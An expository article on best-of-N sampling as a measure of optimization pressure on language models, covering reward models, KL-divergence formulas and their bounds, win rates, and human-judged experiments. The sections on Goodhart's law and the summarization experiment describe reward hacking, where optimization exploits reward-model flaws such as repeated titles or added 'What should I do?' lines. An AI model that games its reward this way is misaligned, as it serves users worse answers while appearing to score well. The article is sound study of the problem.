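# Best-of-N selection as a measure of optimization pressure on language model outputs

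## What best-of-N selection does

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program draws N answers to one prompt, scores each of them, and returns the answer with the highest score. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. Because it is simple, researchers also use it to study how the quality of answers changes as they optimize harder for a score that measures quality imperfectly. A larger N means more optimization pressure.

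### Drawing answers and scoring them

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the tokens so far. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these token probabilities. To sample an answer, a program picks the next token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. Repeated runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different answers, some better than others. The reference model is the unchanged language model that generates the N answers.

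Choosing among the answers requires judging how good they are. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-N, OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of what a developer would like to optimize, and points out that people must check answers carefully to assess either one. Checking every answer this way would take too much work, so developers rank the answers by a proxy score, a number that is easier to obtain and is supposed to track true quality. Studies measure true quality by asking human judges, by checking whether the answer is correct, or by treating a second, fixed scoring model as the truth.

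The proxy score usually comes from a reward model, which is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. Developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and putting in its place a layer that outputs the score. They then train it on human comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

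P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to every score would not change the predictions, as Liu and colleagues note, so the scores have no natural zero. This does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

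In an invented example, the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" and N is four. True quality here is the mark out of ten that a careful human reader would give.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rivers carry salts from rocks to the sea; water evaporates and the salts stay behind | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2 | "Because of the rocks" | 0.3 | 5 |
| 3 | The same explanation as draw 1 at four times the length, with headings and one false claim | 2.1 | 6 |
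| 4 | Fish produce the salt | −0.9 | 1 |

Best-of-4 returns the third answer. Its proxy score is 0.7 higher than the first answer's, which corresponds to a prediction that about two in three people would prefer it. The third answer has a true quality of 6, which is better than the average of 5 expected from a random choice among the four. But the first answer has a true quality of 8, and the program would have returned it if it had stopped after two draws. Additional draws can never lower the proxy score of the returned answer, but they can lower its true quality as well as raise it.

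*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to sample several independent outputs and take either the majority answer or, where something can verify the outputs, the best one. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to select among them. The released version of the model did not offer this method. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the Deep Think mode also generates many ideas at once but can revise and combine them, whereas in best-of-N no draw influences another.

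### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, a term from economics, describes the risk of choosing by a proxy. OpenAI quotes its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes reward hacking as one manifestation of the law. In reward hacking, optimization against an imperfect reward finds answers with high scores but low quality.

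A reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead best-of-N selection, because the average is normally taken over ordinary answers and best-of-N does not return an ordinary answer. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an error, and the error averages zero over everything the reference model produces. An answer can score highest among N because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both. The winners' errors therefore tend to be above zero. As Liu and colleagues put it in their own notation, the gap between proxy score and true quality matters at the answer that optimization selects, and the average gap can be a poor guide to that. They add that optimization can favour answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model, where nobody has tested its accuracy. The symptoms they list include repetitive, overly long and stylistically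 exaggerated answers that people judge poorly.

When the top scores are inflated, quality may still rise, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this, in which the reference model can give only three answers. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and quality 0.4. The proxy score puts 60% of its weight on true quality and 40% on a spurious feature that the rare answer has a lot of. The common answers score 0.62 and 0.48, and the rare one scores 0.64.

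This score is good by ordinary standards. Its correlation with true quality over the reference model's answers is about 0.88, and it ranks the better answer first in about 92% of drawn pairs of different answers. The example was written with training in mind, but it also applies to best-of-N. Best-of-N selects the rare answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

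| N | Chance that the rare answer wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

With a handful of draws, the program nearly always finds the best answer and seldom draws the rare one, so average quality rises at first and peaks at N = 4. After that, more draws do little except increase the chance of drawing the rare answer. From N = 19 onward, the selected answers are worse on average than a single unselected draw. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would miss the decline.

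Researchers call it overoptimization when true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* study this effect. The three-answer example is contrived, so it can't be used to estimate how common such answers are among a real model's outputs, or how large N must be before they matter.

### Why researchers study optimization this way

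The usual alternative to best-of-N is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights in steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the reference model. The model's final distance from its starting point depends on the size of the penalty, the size of the steps and the length of training, and researchers have to estimate that distance after training. If quality falls, the cause may be the proxy score or something in the training.

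Best-of-N removes most of these complications. It never changes the weights, so every answer it returns is one the reference model could have given. The experimenter sets N exactly. OpenAI says the method suits empirical studies of Goodhart's law because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse mathematically.

The ease of analysis comes from the fact that one can write down the distribution of the selected answers. Suppose that no two answers have the same score, and take an answer whose score is higher than a fraction u of what the reference model produces. For this answer to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, and the chance of that is u^(N−1). The answer could have come up in any of the N positions, so selection multiplies its original probability by

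N × u^(N−1)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this result in terms of probability densities. With N = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as probable as before, an answer at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times, and the median answer half as probable. Answers near the bottom are almost never selected. The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so a huge lead over the second-best answer has the same effect as a tiny one.

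Where a model has only a few possible answers, the same one may come up twice, and the formula needs a small change. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) quotes the exact version from earlier work. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N then returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

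The first term is the chance that no draw scores higher than y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where every draw scores lower than y, since y was not drawn in those cases. For the rare answer in the three-answer example, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.98, which gives 1 − 0.98^N, as above.

### Measuring the change: KL divergence, nats and bits

N is a count of draws, and it applies only to best-of-N. To compare best-of-N with other methods one needs a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers, whatever did the moving. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each answer, take the probability after selection, divide it by the probability before selection, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Then average these logarithms over the selected answers:

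KL = sum over all answers y of P_after(y) × log( P_after(y) / P_before(y) )

If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the KL divergence is 0. Otherwise the divergence is positive. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A simple filter illustrates the units. Suppose a program draws answers until one falls in a chosen set, and returns that answer. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in the set. OpenAI uses this case to explain the measure. Keeping only the best half of the answers gives a divergence of one bit, keeping the best quarter gives two bits, and keeping the best eighth gives three. One nat corresponds to keeping about 37%. Always returning the rare answer from the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.02, would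 give 3.9 nats, or 5.6 bits.

Best-of-N is a softer filter, because an inferior answer still gets through when every draw is inferior. Imagine a reference model that gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, with a proxy score that always ranks right above wrong. Best-of-2 fails only if both draws are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The right answer has gone from probability 1/2 to 3/4, a ratio of 1.5, and the wrong one from 1/2 to 1/4, a ratio of 0.5. The KL divergence is

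0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

or about 0.19 bits. With four draws the right answer has probability 15/16, and the KL divergence comes to 0.46 nats, or 0.66 bits. However large N becomes, it cannot exceed one bit here, because once the answer is always right there is nothing left to select.

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, regardless of whether the answers got better or worse. If the score in this example ranked wrong answers above right ones, best-of-2 would give the same 0.131 nats but make the answers worse. Likewise, when no two answers tie, ranking them alphabetically moves the distribution exactly as far as ranking them with an excellent reward model. Studies of overoptimization therefore track both the amount of selection and the true quality of the selected answers.

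A real language model can give an enormous number of answers to most prompts, so the one-bit ceiling does not apply. The amount of selection then grows roughly as the logarithm of N, according to a formula that researchers long treated as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the formula is an upper bound.

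## Calculating the amount of selection from N

### Deriving the formula

Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. This expression is enough to calculate the amount of selection. We assume for now that no two answers have the same score and that each answer is very improbable, so u can take practically any value between 0 and 1.

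The percentile of one random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The winner's percentile, u, therefore has density N × u^(N−1).

The KL divergence is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. The ratio depends on an answer only through its percentile, so there is no need to sum over all possible texts. An average over u is enough:

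KL = average of log( N × u^(N−1) ) = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u)

Both averages run over winners, and the logarithms are natural. Integration by parts gives the average of log u for a winner, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ N u^(N−1) log u du = [ u^N log u ] − ∫ u^(N−1) du = 0 − 1/N

Putting −1/N into the line above gives the formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Nothing in it depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model.

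A simple estimate of the amount of selection is log N, since best-of-N roughly takes the top 1/N of the distribution. OpenAI calls this estimate roughly correct, but it is almost one nat too high when N is large, because the winner often comes from outside the top 1/N. With N = 64, the chance that at least one draw lands in the top 1/64 is 1 − (63/64)^64, or about 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the winner ranks below the top 1/64.

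| N | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Going from N to 2N draws adds log 2 − 1/(2N) nats, or 1 − 0.72/N bits. The step from one draw to two adds 0.28 bits, and the step from two to four adds 0.64. The step from 64 to 128 adds 0.99 bits, and each later doubling adds about one bit. Each further bit therefore takes about twice as many draws as the one before. OpenAI calls this slow growth the method's main limitation and illustrates it with the last row of the table, where reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

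### Three measures that share the name "bits"

The strength of best-of-64 in bits may refer to any of three numbers. The KL divergence is 4.6 bits. The top 1/64 of the distribution corresponds to 6 bits. A measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed in 2008 gives about 6.8 bits on average.

The 6-bit figure is the exact KL divergence of the simple filter from the previous section, which draws answers until one passes a fixed score threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat. If one answer in 64 passes the threshold, the filter applies 6 bits of selection and needs 64 draws on average. Best-of-64 is a softer filter that always makes exactly 64 draws and applies 1.4 bits less.

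Yudkowsky proposed his measure in the post *Measuring Optimization Power* to quantify how small a target an optimizer hits. One ranks all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, finds the fraction at least as good as the outcome that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes gives 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, replaces the count, or whatever other measure of the number of outcomes is used, with a default probability distribution that describes what would happen without optimization. It then averages the result over the outcomes an action can produce. One commenter on the 2023 post regards choosing the default as the whole difficulty in applying the measure to agents in the world, but best-of-N already has a default distribution, the reference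 model.

To compute the average for best-of-N, write s for the share of answers that score at least as high as the winner. For a single random draw, s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and −log s then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same distribution that engineers use for the lifetimes of parts that fail at random. The winner has the smallest s and therefore the longest "lifetime" of the N. If N such parts start together, the first failure comes after 1/N units of time on average, the next after a further 1/(N−1), and so on up to the last survivor, which takes one more unit. The average for the winner is therefore

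1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N nats

For N = 64 the sum is 4.74 nats, or 6.84 bits.

| N | KL divergence (bits) | Top 1/N (bits) | Average of Yudkowsky's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 3.01 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 6 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |

The first row shows that Yudkowsky's measure includes luck as well as selection. A single draw involves no selection, but the measure still averages 1.44 bits because a random answer is sometimes a good one. Subtracting this baseline from the value at N = 64 leaves 5.4 bits, which still doesn't equal the KL divergence.

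The rest of the difference comes from how much each measure counts an unusually good winner. Best-of-64 makes no answer more than 64 times as probable as before, so no winner can contribute more than 6 bits to the KL divergence, and a winner from low in the ranking contributes a negative amount. Yudkowsky's measure has no upper limit, so a winner that only one answer in a million would equal or beat counts for about 20 bits.

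For large N, the three columns differ by constants. The KL divergence is 1.44 bits below log2 N and the average of Yudkowsky's measure is 0.83 bits above it, so all three rise by one bit each time N doubles. The effect of an extra bit is therefore the same under each measure, but the meaning of a total depends on which measure is used. A reader who takes "6 bits" as a KL divergence would think it requires about 173 draws, when the writer may have meant log2 N, which requires 64.

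All three also ignore the size of the differences between scores. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* criticizes Yudkowsky's measure for this, arguing that the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The post tries several ways to use numerical utilities but finds none satisfactory. In one of them, a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low.

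### Why the formula is an upper bound

The derivation assumes that each individual answer is very improbable. Papers on best-of-N have commonly left this assumption unstated and given log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite six works that do this, including OpenAI's post, and use a coin-flip counterexample to show that the formula is not always exact.

The coin works like the right-or-wrong example in the previous section, with two equally likely answers and a proxy score that prefers one of them. For any N, the KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability 1/2^N. That entropy shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the divergence rises towards a limit of log 2, which is one bit or 0.693 nats. The formula has no such limit.

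| N | Formula (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

The formula keeps climbing after selection has stopped doing anything, and the error has no limit.

We can see why the error always goes in this direction by laying all possible answers end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, and giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Picking a random point on the line and returning the answer whose stretch contains it is the same as drawing from the reference model. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the rightmost. By the derivation above, the KL divergence of the rightmost point's position from that of a single random point is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. But the program returns only the answer, not the position within its stretch. Discarding information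 can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the divergence between answers is at most the divergence between positions.

In the coin example, every point in the right half of the line gives the better answer. With 64 draws, the rightmost point lies beyond 0.95 about 96% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw. However, someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the point was at 0.95 or 0.55.

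### How large the error can be

The loss in each stretch depends on its length, so the formula is accurate when all the stretches are short. Beirami and colleagues turn this into a bound. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most

2N(N − 1)δ nats

The bound in terms of δ follows from a sharper one that replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. N draws contain N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the sharper bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch. This gives a simple practical check, since the formula is nearly exact if batches of N answers almost never contain the same text twice.

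Long answers pass the check easily. Even if the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.9^200, about 7 in ten billion. If no answer is more probable than that, the error at N = 64 is below 0.00001 nats. At N = 60,000 the bound on the error is about 5 nats, half the formula's value, which is too large to be much use. The true error is probably far smaller. In numerical tests with L equally likely answers, the formula stayed close to the true value while N was well below L and failed once N exceeded L, whereas the bound becomes useless when N is around the square root of L.

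The formula overestimates the amount of selection when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 9B model on four prompts hand-picked from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. One was "What is the capital of France?", to which the model gives much the same reply every time. On prompts of this kind, the formula's result was already well above the true value at around 20 draws. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, and a second run that scored answers by brevity showed a similar pattern.

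When one answer has the highest score and the reference model produces it with probability ε, the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε), however large N is. For large N, the formula therefore overestimates the divergence by at least about log(Nε). In the previous section's three-answer example, where the top-scoring answer has probability 0.02, the true divergence at N = 64 is 2.45 nats and the formula gives 3.17.

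The KL divergence does not always rise smoothly to its ceiling. One of the test cases has five possible answers. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. A few draws are enough to find the best of the four common answers, and the divergence then stays at about log 4, or 1.4 nats, until N approaches 10,000. The rare answer then begins to appear, and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. Over the flat stretch, a researcher who plotted results against the formula would report steadily increasing selection when it was barely increasing.

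### Estimating the true value

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires the probability and the score of every possible answer, which is out of reach for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the answer the program returns. Let ε be the probability of that answer under the reference model, which the program can get by multiplying the token probabilities. The estimate is

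(1 − ε)^N × [ log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) × log( (1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε )

This is the divergence that would result if the returned answer had the highest score of all possible answers and every lower-scoring answer were individually improbable. The last term covers the top answer, and the first covers the rest. When Nε is tiny, the expression reduces to the old formula. When Nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), the maximum for an answer of that probability. For the coin, it gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.67 nats at N = 2, 4 and 8, while the true values are 0.13, 0.46 and 0.67.

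The estimate always lies between zero and the old formula's value, but it is random because it depends on which answer wins. It varies a good deal when a rare high-scoring answer appears in only some batches, so one has to average it over repeated runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is never below the true divergence. They found no exception in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but the conjecture has not been proved.

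In studies that plot quality against the formula, the true amount of selection is at most the plotted amount, so best-of-N achieved the reported gain with that many nats or fewer.

### Tied scores and other measures of distance

The proof by Beirami and colleagues requires a finite set of answers, each with a different score. Real scores often tie, most obviously when they record only whether an answer passes or fails a check. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same upper bound without either restriction. That proof requires that the same random rule can recover the distribution of answers from their scores for both winners and ordinary draws. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition.

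His proof uses the exponential lifetimes from the calculation of Yudkowsky's measure. The KL divergence between the largest of N exponential variables and a single one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. A fixed rule turns each exponential variable into a score, and another turns the score into an answer. Each step can lose information but not add any, so the divergence between the best-of-N answer and a single sampled answer is no larger. The two divergences are equal when the set of answers is infinite, each answer has its own score, and the scores have a continuous distribution without gaps.

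Tied scores can make the formula badly wrong even when all the texts are different. Suppose a reference model solves a maths problem in 10% of its attempts, no two attempts share the same wording, and a checker gives 1 to correct attempts and 0 to the rest. Selection can at most raise the share of correct attempts from 10% to 100%, which makes each correct text ten times as probable. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. At N = 64 it is 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. Counting duplicate texts would not reveal this error, because the bound 2N(N − 1)δ applies only when scores are distinct.

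Mroueh also bounds other measures of distance in the same way. The total variation distance is the largest change that selection makes in the probability of any set of answers. For best-of-N it is at most

N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1))

which comes to 0.47 at N = 4 and 0.92 at N = 64. It can never exceed 1, so it hardly separates N = 64 from N = 1,000, and this is one reason to prefer the KL divergence for tracking strong selection. Reversing the KL divergence, so that the average runs over ordinary answers instead of selected ones, gives a bound of N − 1 − log N. At N = 64 that is 58.8 nats, against 3.17 in the usual direction. The reversed figure is so large because best-of-64 makes the lower half of the ranking all but impossible, and half of all ordinary answers come from there.

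### The win rate

A more intuitive summary is the chance that the winner scores higher than one fresh draw from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that this win rate is at most

N / (N + 1)

If we draw N + 1 answers, give N of them to best-of-N and use the last as its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N has the best one with probability N/(N + 1). Identical answers produce ties, which lower the win rate. In the coin example it approaches 0.75, because best-of-N almost always returns the better answer when N is large, and its opponent matches it half the time. If no answer has a probability above δ, the shortfall from N/(N + 1) is at most (N − 1)δ/2, which grows linearly with N rather than quadratically. The win rate is therefore less sensitive to repeated answers than the KL divergence.

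By this measure, best-of-4 beats a single sample 80% of the time and best-of-64 does so 98.5% of the time, so a 16-fold increase in N adds only 18.5 percentage points. A win here means a higher proxy score, and human judges comparing the same two answers could produce a very different win rate.

Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that one answer in 64 passes has a win rate of 99.2% at a KL divergence of 4.16 nats. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence at N = 173 with a slightly higher win rate of 99.4%, but it needs 173 draws, compared with an average of 64 for rewind-and-repeat. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that, in general, best-of-N has the higher win rate for a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat has the higher win rate for a given amount of computing.

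### Proxy score gained per nat

Several papers claim that best-of-N gains nearly as much proxy score as any method could at the same KL divergence. To test the claim one has to know the best possible result. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that among all distributions within a given KL divergence of the reference model, exactly one has the highest average score. It is the exponentially tilted distribution:

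P_tilted(y) = P_reference(y) × e^(β × score of y) / Z

The number β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability by e^β. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce this distribution if training worked perfectly.

The proof rests on an identity. For any distribution P,

β × (average score under P) − KL(P from reference) = log Z − KL(P from tilted)

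The right-hand side is largest when P is the tilted distribution itself, because the last term is then zero. If P uses the same number of nats as the tilted distribution but has a lower average score, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is β times the difference in average score. Methods that score almost equally well for the same number of nats must therefore give almost the same answers.

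Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by N × u^(N−1), which depends on rank, whereas the tilt depends on the score. How far best-of-N's gain falls short of the tilt's at the same KL divergence depends on how the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, a tilt shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, and a shift of t standard deviations produces a KL divergence of t²/2 nats. The largest possible gain for a given KL divergence is then √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The table compares this maximum with the average highest score among N draws from a bell curve.

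| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-N (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

Mroueh proves that the same square-root expression, with a suitable constant in place of the standard deviation, is an upper bound for any alignment method whenever the scores of the reference model's answers have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that, under what it calls strong assumptions, best-of-N behaves approximately like a tilt whose strength β grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N.

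With other score distributions, best-of-N can be far from efficient. Suppose one answer in a hundred scores close to 100 and the rest score close to 0, differing only in the third decimal place. Best-of-2 finds a high-scoring answer 2% of the time. Most of its 0.19 nats come from ranking the low-scoring answers by differences too small to matter. A tilt with the same 0.19 nats barely changes the relative probabilities of those answers and produces a high-scoring one 12% of the time. At N = 64, the figures are 47% for best-of-N and 80% for the tilt.

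Yang and colleagues show that this kind of waste disappears in a simplified model of long texts. Each answer consists of m independently drawn tokens, and its score is the sum of the token scores. They let N grow with length as e^(mδ), where δ is a fixed number of nats per token. As m increases, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero, and so does the difference between their average scores per token.

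Both conditions are unrealistic, because real tokens depend heavily on the ones before them and reward models score whole answers. The required N is also enormous. Even at 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 200 tokens would need e^20 draws, or nearly half a billion. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* partly relaxes the conditions by proving the same limit for texts in which each token depends on a limited number of preceding tokens and the score adds up contributions from neighbouring contexts, but the required N remains the same.

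Numerical trials give some support for the approximation at realistic values of N. With randomly generated probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 possible answers, Yang and colleagues found a KL divergence of at most 0.01 between best-of-N and the tilted distribution for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, the divergence stayed below 0.5. Random scores rarely produce the lopsided pattern in the example above, so these trials are weak evidence about cases like it. Mroueh proves an upper bound for finite N and bounded scores. It shrinks as 1/√N but includes a factor that grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt. The tilt must get stronger as N grows, so the bound can easily be too loose to use.

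*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reaches a firmer conclusion by changing what counts as success. A reward model that learns from comparisons tells us which answer people would prefer, and one can stretch or squeeze its scores without changing any preference. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch therefore replace average score with win rate. Since the win rate equals the average percentile of the returned answer, the best possible distribution is a tilt by percentile, with weights proportional to e^(cu). Its win rate and KL divergence have closed forms:

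win rate = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1))

KL = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

Choosing c to match the KL divergence of best-of-2 gives a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. This gap of less than one percentage point is the largest at any N. At N = 4 the two rates are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at N = 64 they agree to two decimal places. These results hold for any continuous score distribution, including the lopsided one, where the tiny differences between low-scoring answers now count as wins.

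Best-of-N weights an answer at percentile u by N × u^(N−1), which equals N × e^((N−1) log u), so it is always an exact exponential tilt with log u in place of the score. It is fully efficient, meaning that it gains the highest average proxy score possible for that amount of selection, only if the proxy score rises in proportion to log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that this happens only when the share of answers below a given score grows exponentially up to a maximum score and stops there. Such scores bunch together near the top, so moving from the top 2% to the top 1% of answers gains very little, while the worst answers lie far below the rest. Best-of-N is inefficient when the reward model instead gives a few answers scores far above all the others.

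## Experiments judged by people, and how the curve is estimated

No formula in N can predict how people will rate the selected answers, so their ratings have to be measured in experiments. Researchers at OpenAI reported two early such experiments, in 2020 and 2021.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For their best-of-N experiment, they drew summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They tested values of N up to 2,048 and repeated the selection with four proxy scores.

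One score was ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The other three were reward models. Two were the final versions, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the third was an earlier small version trained on about three-quarters as much data. When ROUGE was used to select summaries, human-judged quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. Quality also appeared to fall much faster after the peak.

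On pairs of ordinary summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE matched a labeler's choice 57.7% of the time, so best-of-2 by ROUGE would return the summary that a labeler prefers slightly more often than not. The small and large reward models matched labelers' choices 65.8% and 70.8% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. These rates were lower on summaries from a model already improved by reinforcement learning. ROUGE fell to 49.9%, no better than chance, and the larger reward model fell to 62.3%. Labelers also found these pairs harder, agreeing with each other on only about 60% of them.

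The reward models had flaws that selection with a large N could exploit. When Stiennon and colleagues tested them on artificial summaries, the larger model preferred a post's title repeated twice to the title alone in about 42% of cases. The smaller model was biased toward summaries that asked for advice. Even on a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised its score about two times in three. Both models also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, although the 48-token limit probably kept this bias from doing much harm.

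The reward models may also have held up well because their training data included best-of-N summaries. About 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final versions included at least one such summary, with N between 8 and 512, but only 328 involved best-of-512. A reward model trained only on ordinary answers might hold up less well.

The appendix that describes this experiment is also the source of the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which puts best-of-2,048 at most 6.6 nats from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the formula to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning. At the same average proxy score, people found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the reference model. The paper also has a graph of reinforcement learning at up to about 250 nats. As optimization continues, human preference first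 rises and then collapses, until the reward model's scores run opposite to people's preferences. This graph is not evidence of a collapse under best-of-N at 6.6 nats or less.

### Answers researched on the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-N to a harder task. They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser, quoting passages, and writing an answer of about a paragraph with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The reference model learned from recordings of people doing the same task, and the reward model from about 16,000 human comparisons. Each draw was a whole browsing session and the resulting answer. The researchers tried N = 4, 16 and 64.

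| Comparison, using the 175-billion-parameter model | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against a single answer from the reference model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against a single answer from the reference model | 58% |
| Best-of-64 against answers by the people who recorded the demonstrations | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the highest-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

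The first row isolates the effect of selection, because the same model wrote both answers. According to OpenAI, best-of-4 already produced a significant improvement. The main comparisons with human writers also included a small model with N = 4 and a medium one with N = 16, but the differences among those three systems reflect model size as well as N.

Disagreement among the judges accounts for some of the gap between the 68% preference rate and the 98.5% limit that Beirami and colleagues proved for wins by proxy score. Labelers in this study agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every comparison is equally hard, one answer is always truly better, and labelers make independent mistakes, that level of agreement implies that each labeler picks the better answer about 84% of the time. Best-of-64 with a perfect reward model would then score about 83%. Under these assumptions, noise in the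 judgments accounts for about half the gap and reward model errors for the other half. This division is rough because real comparisons vary in difficulty.

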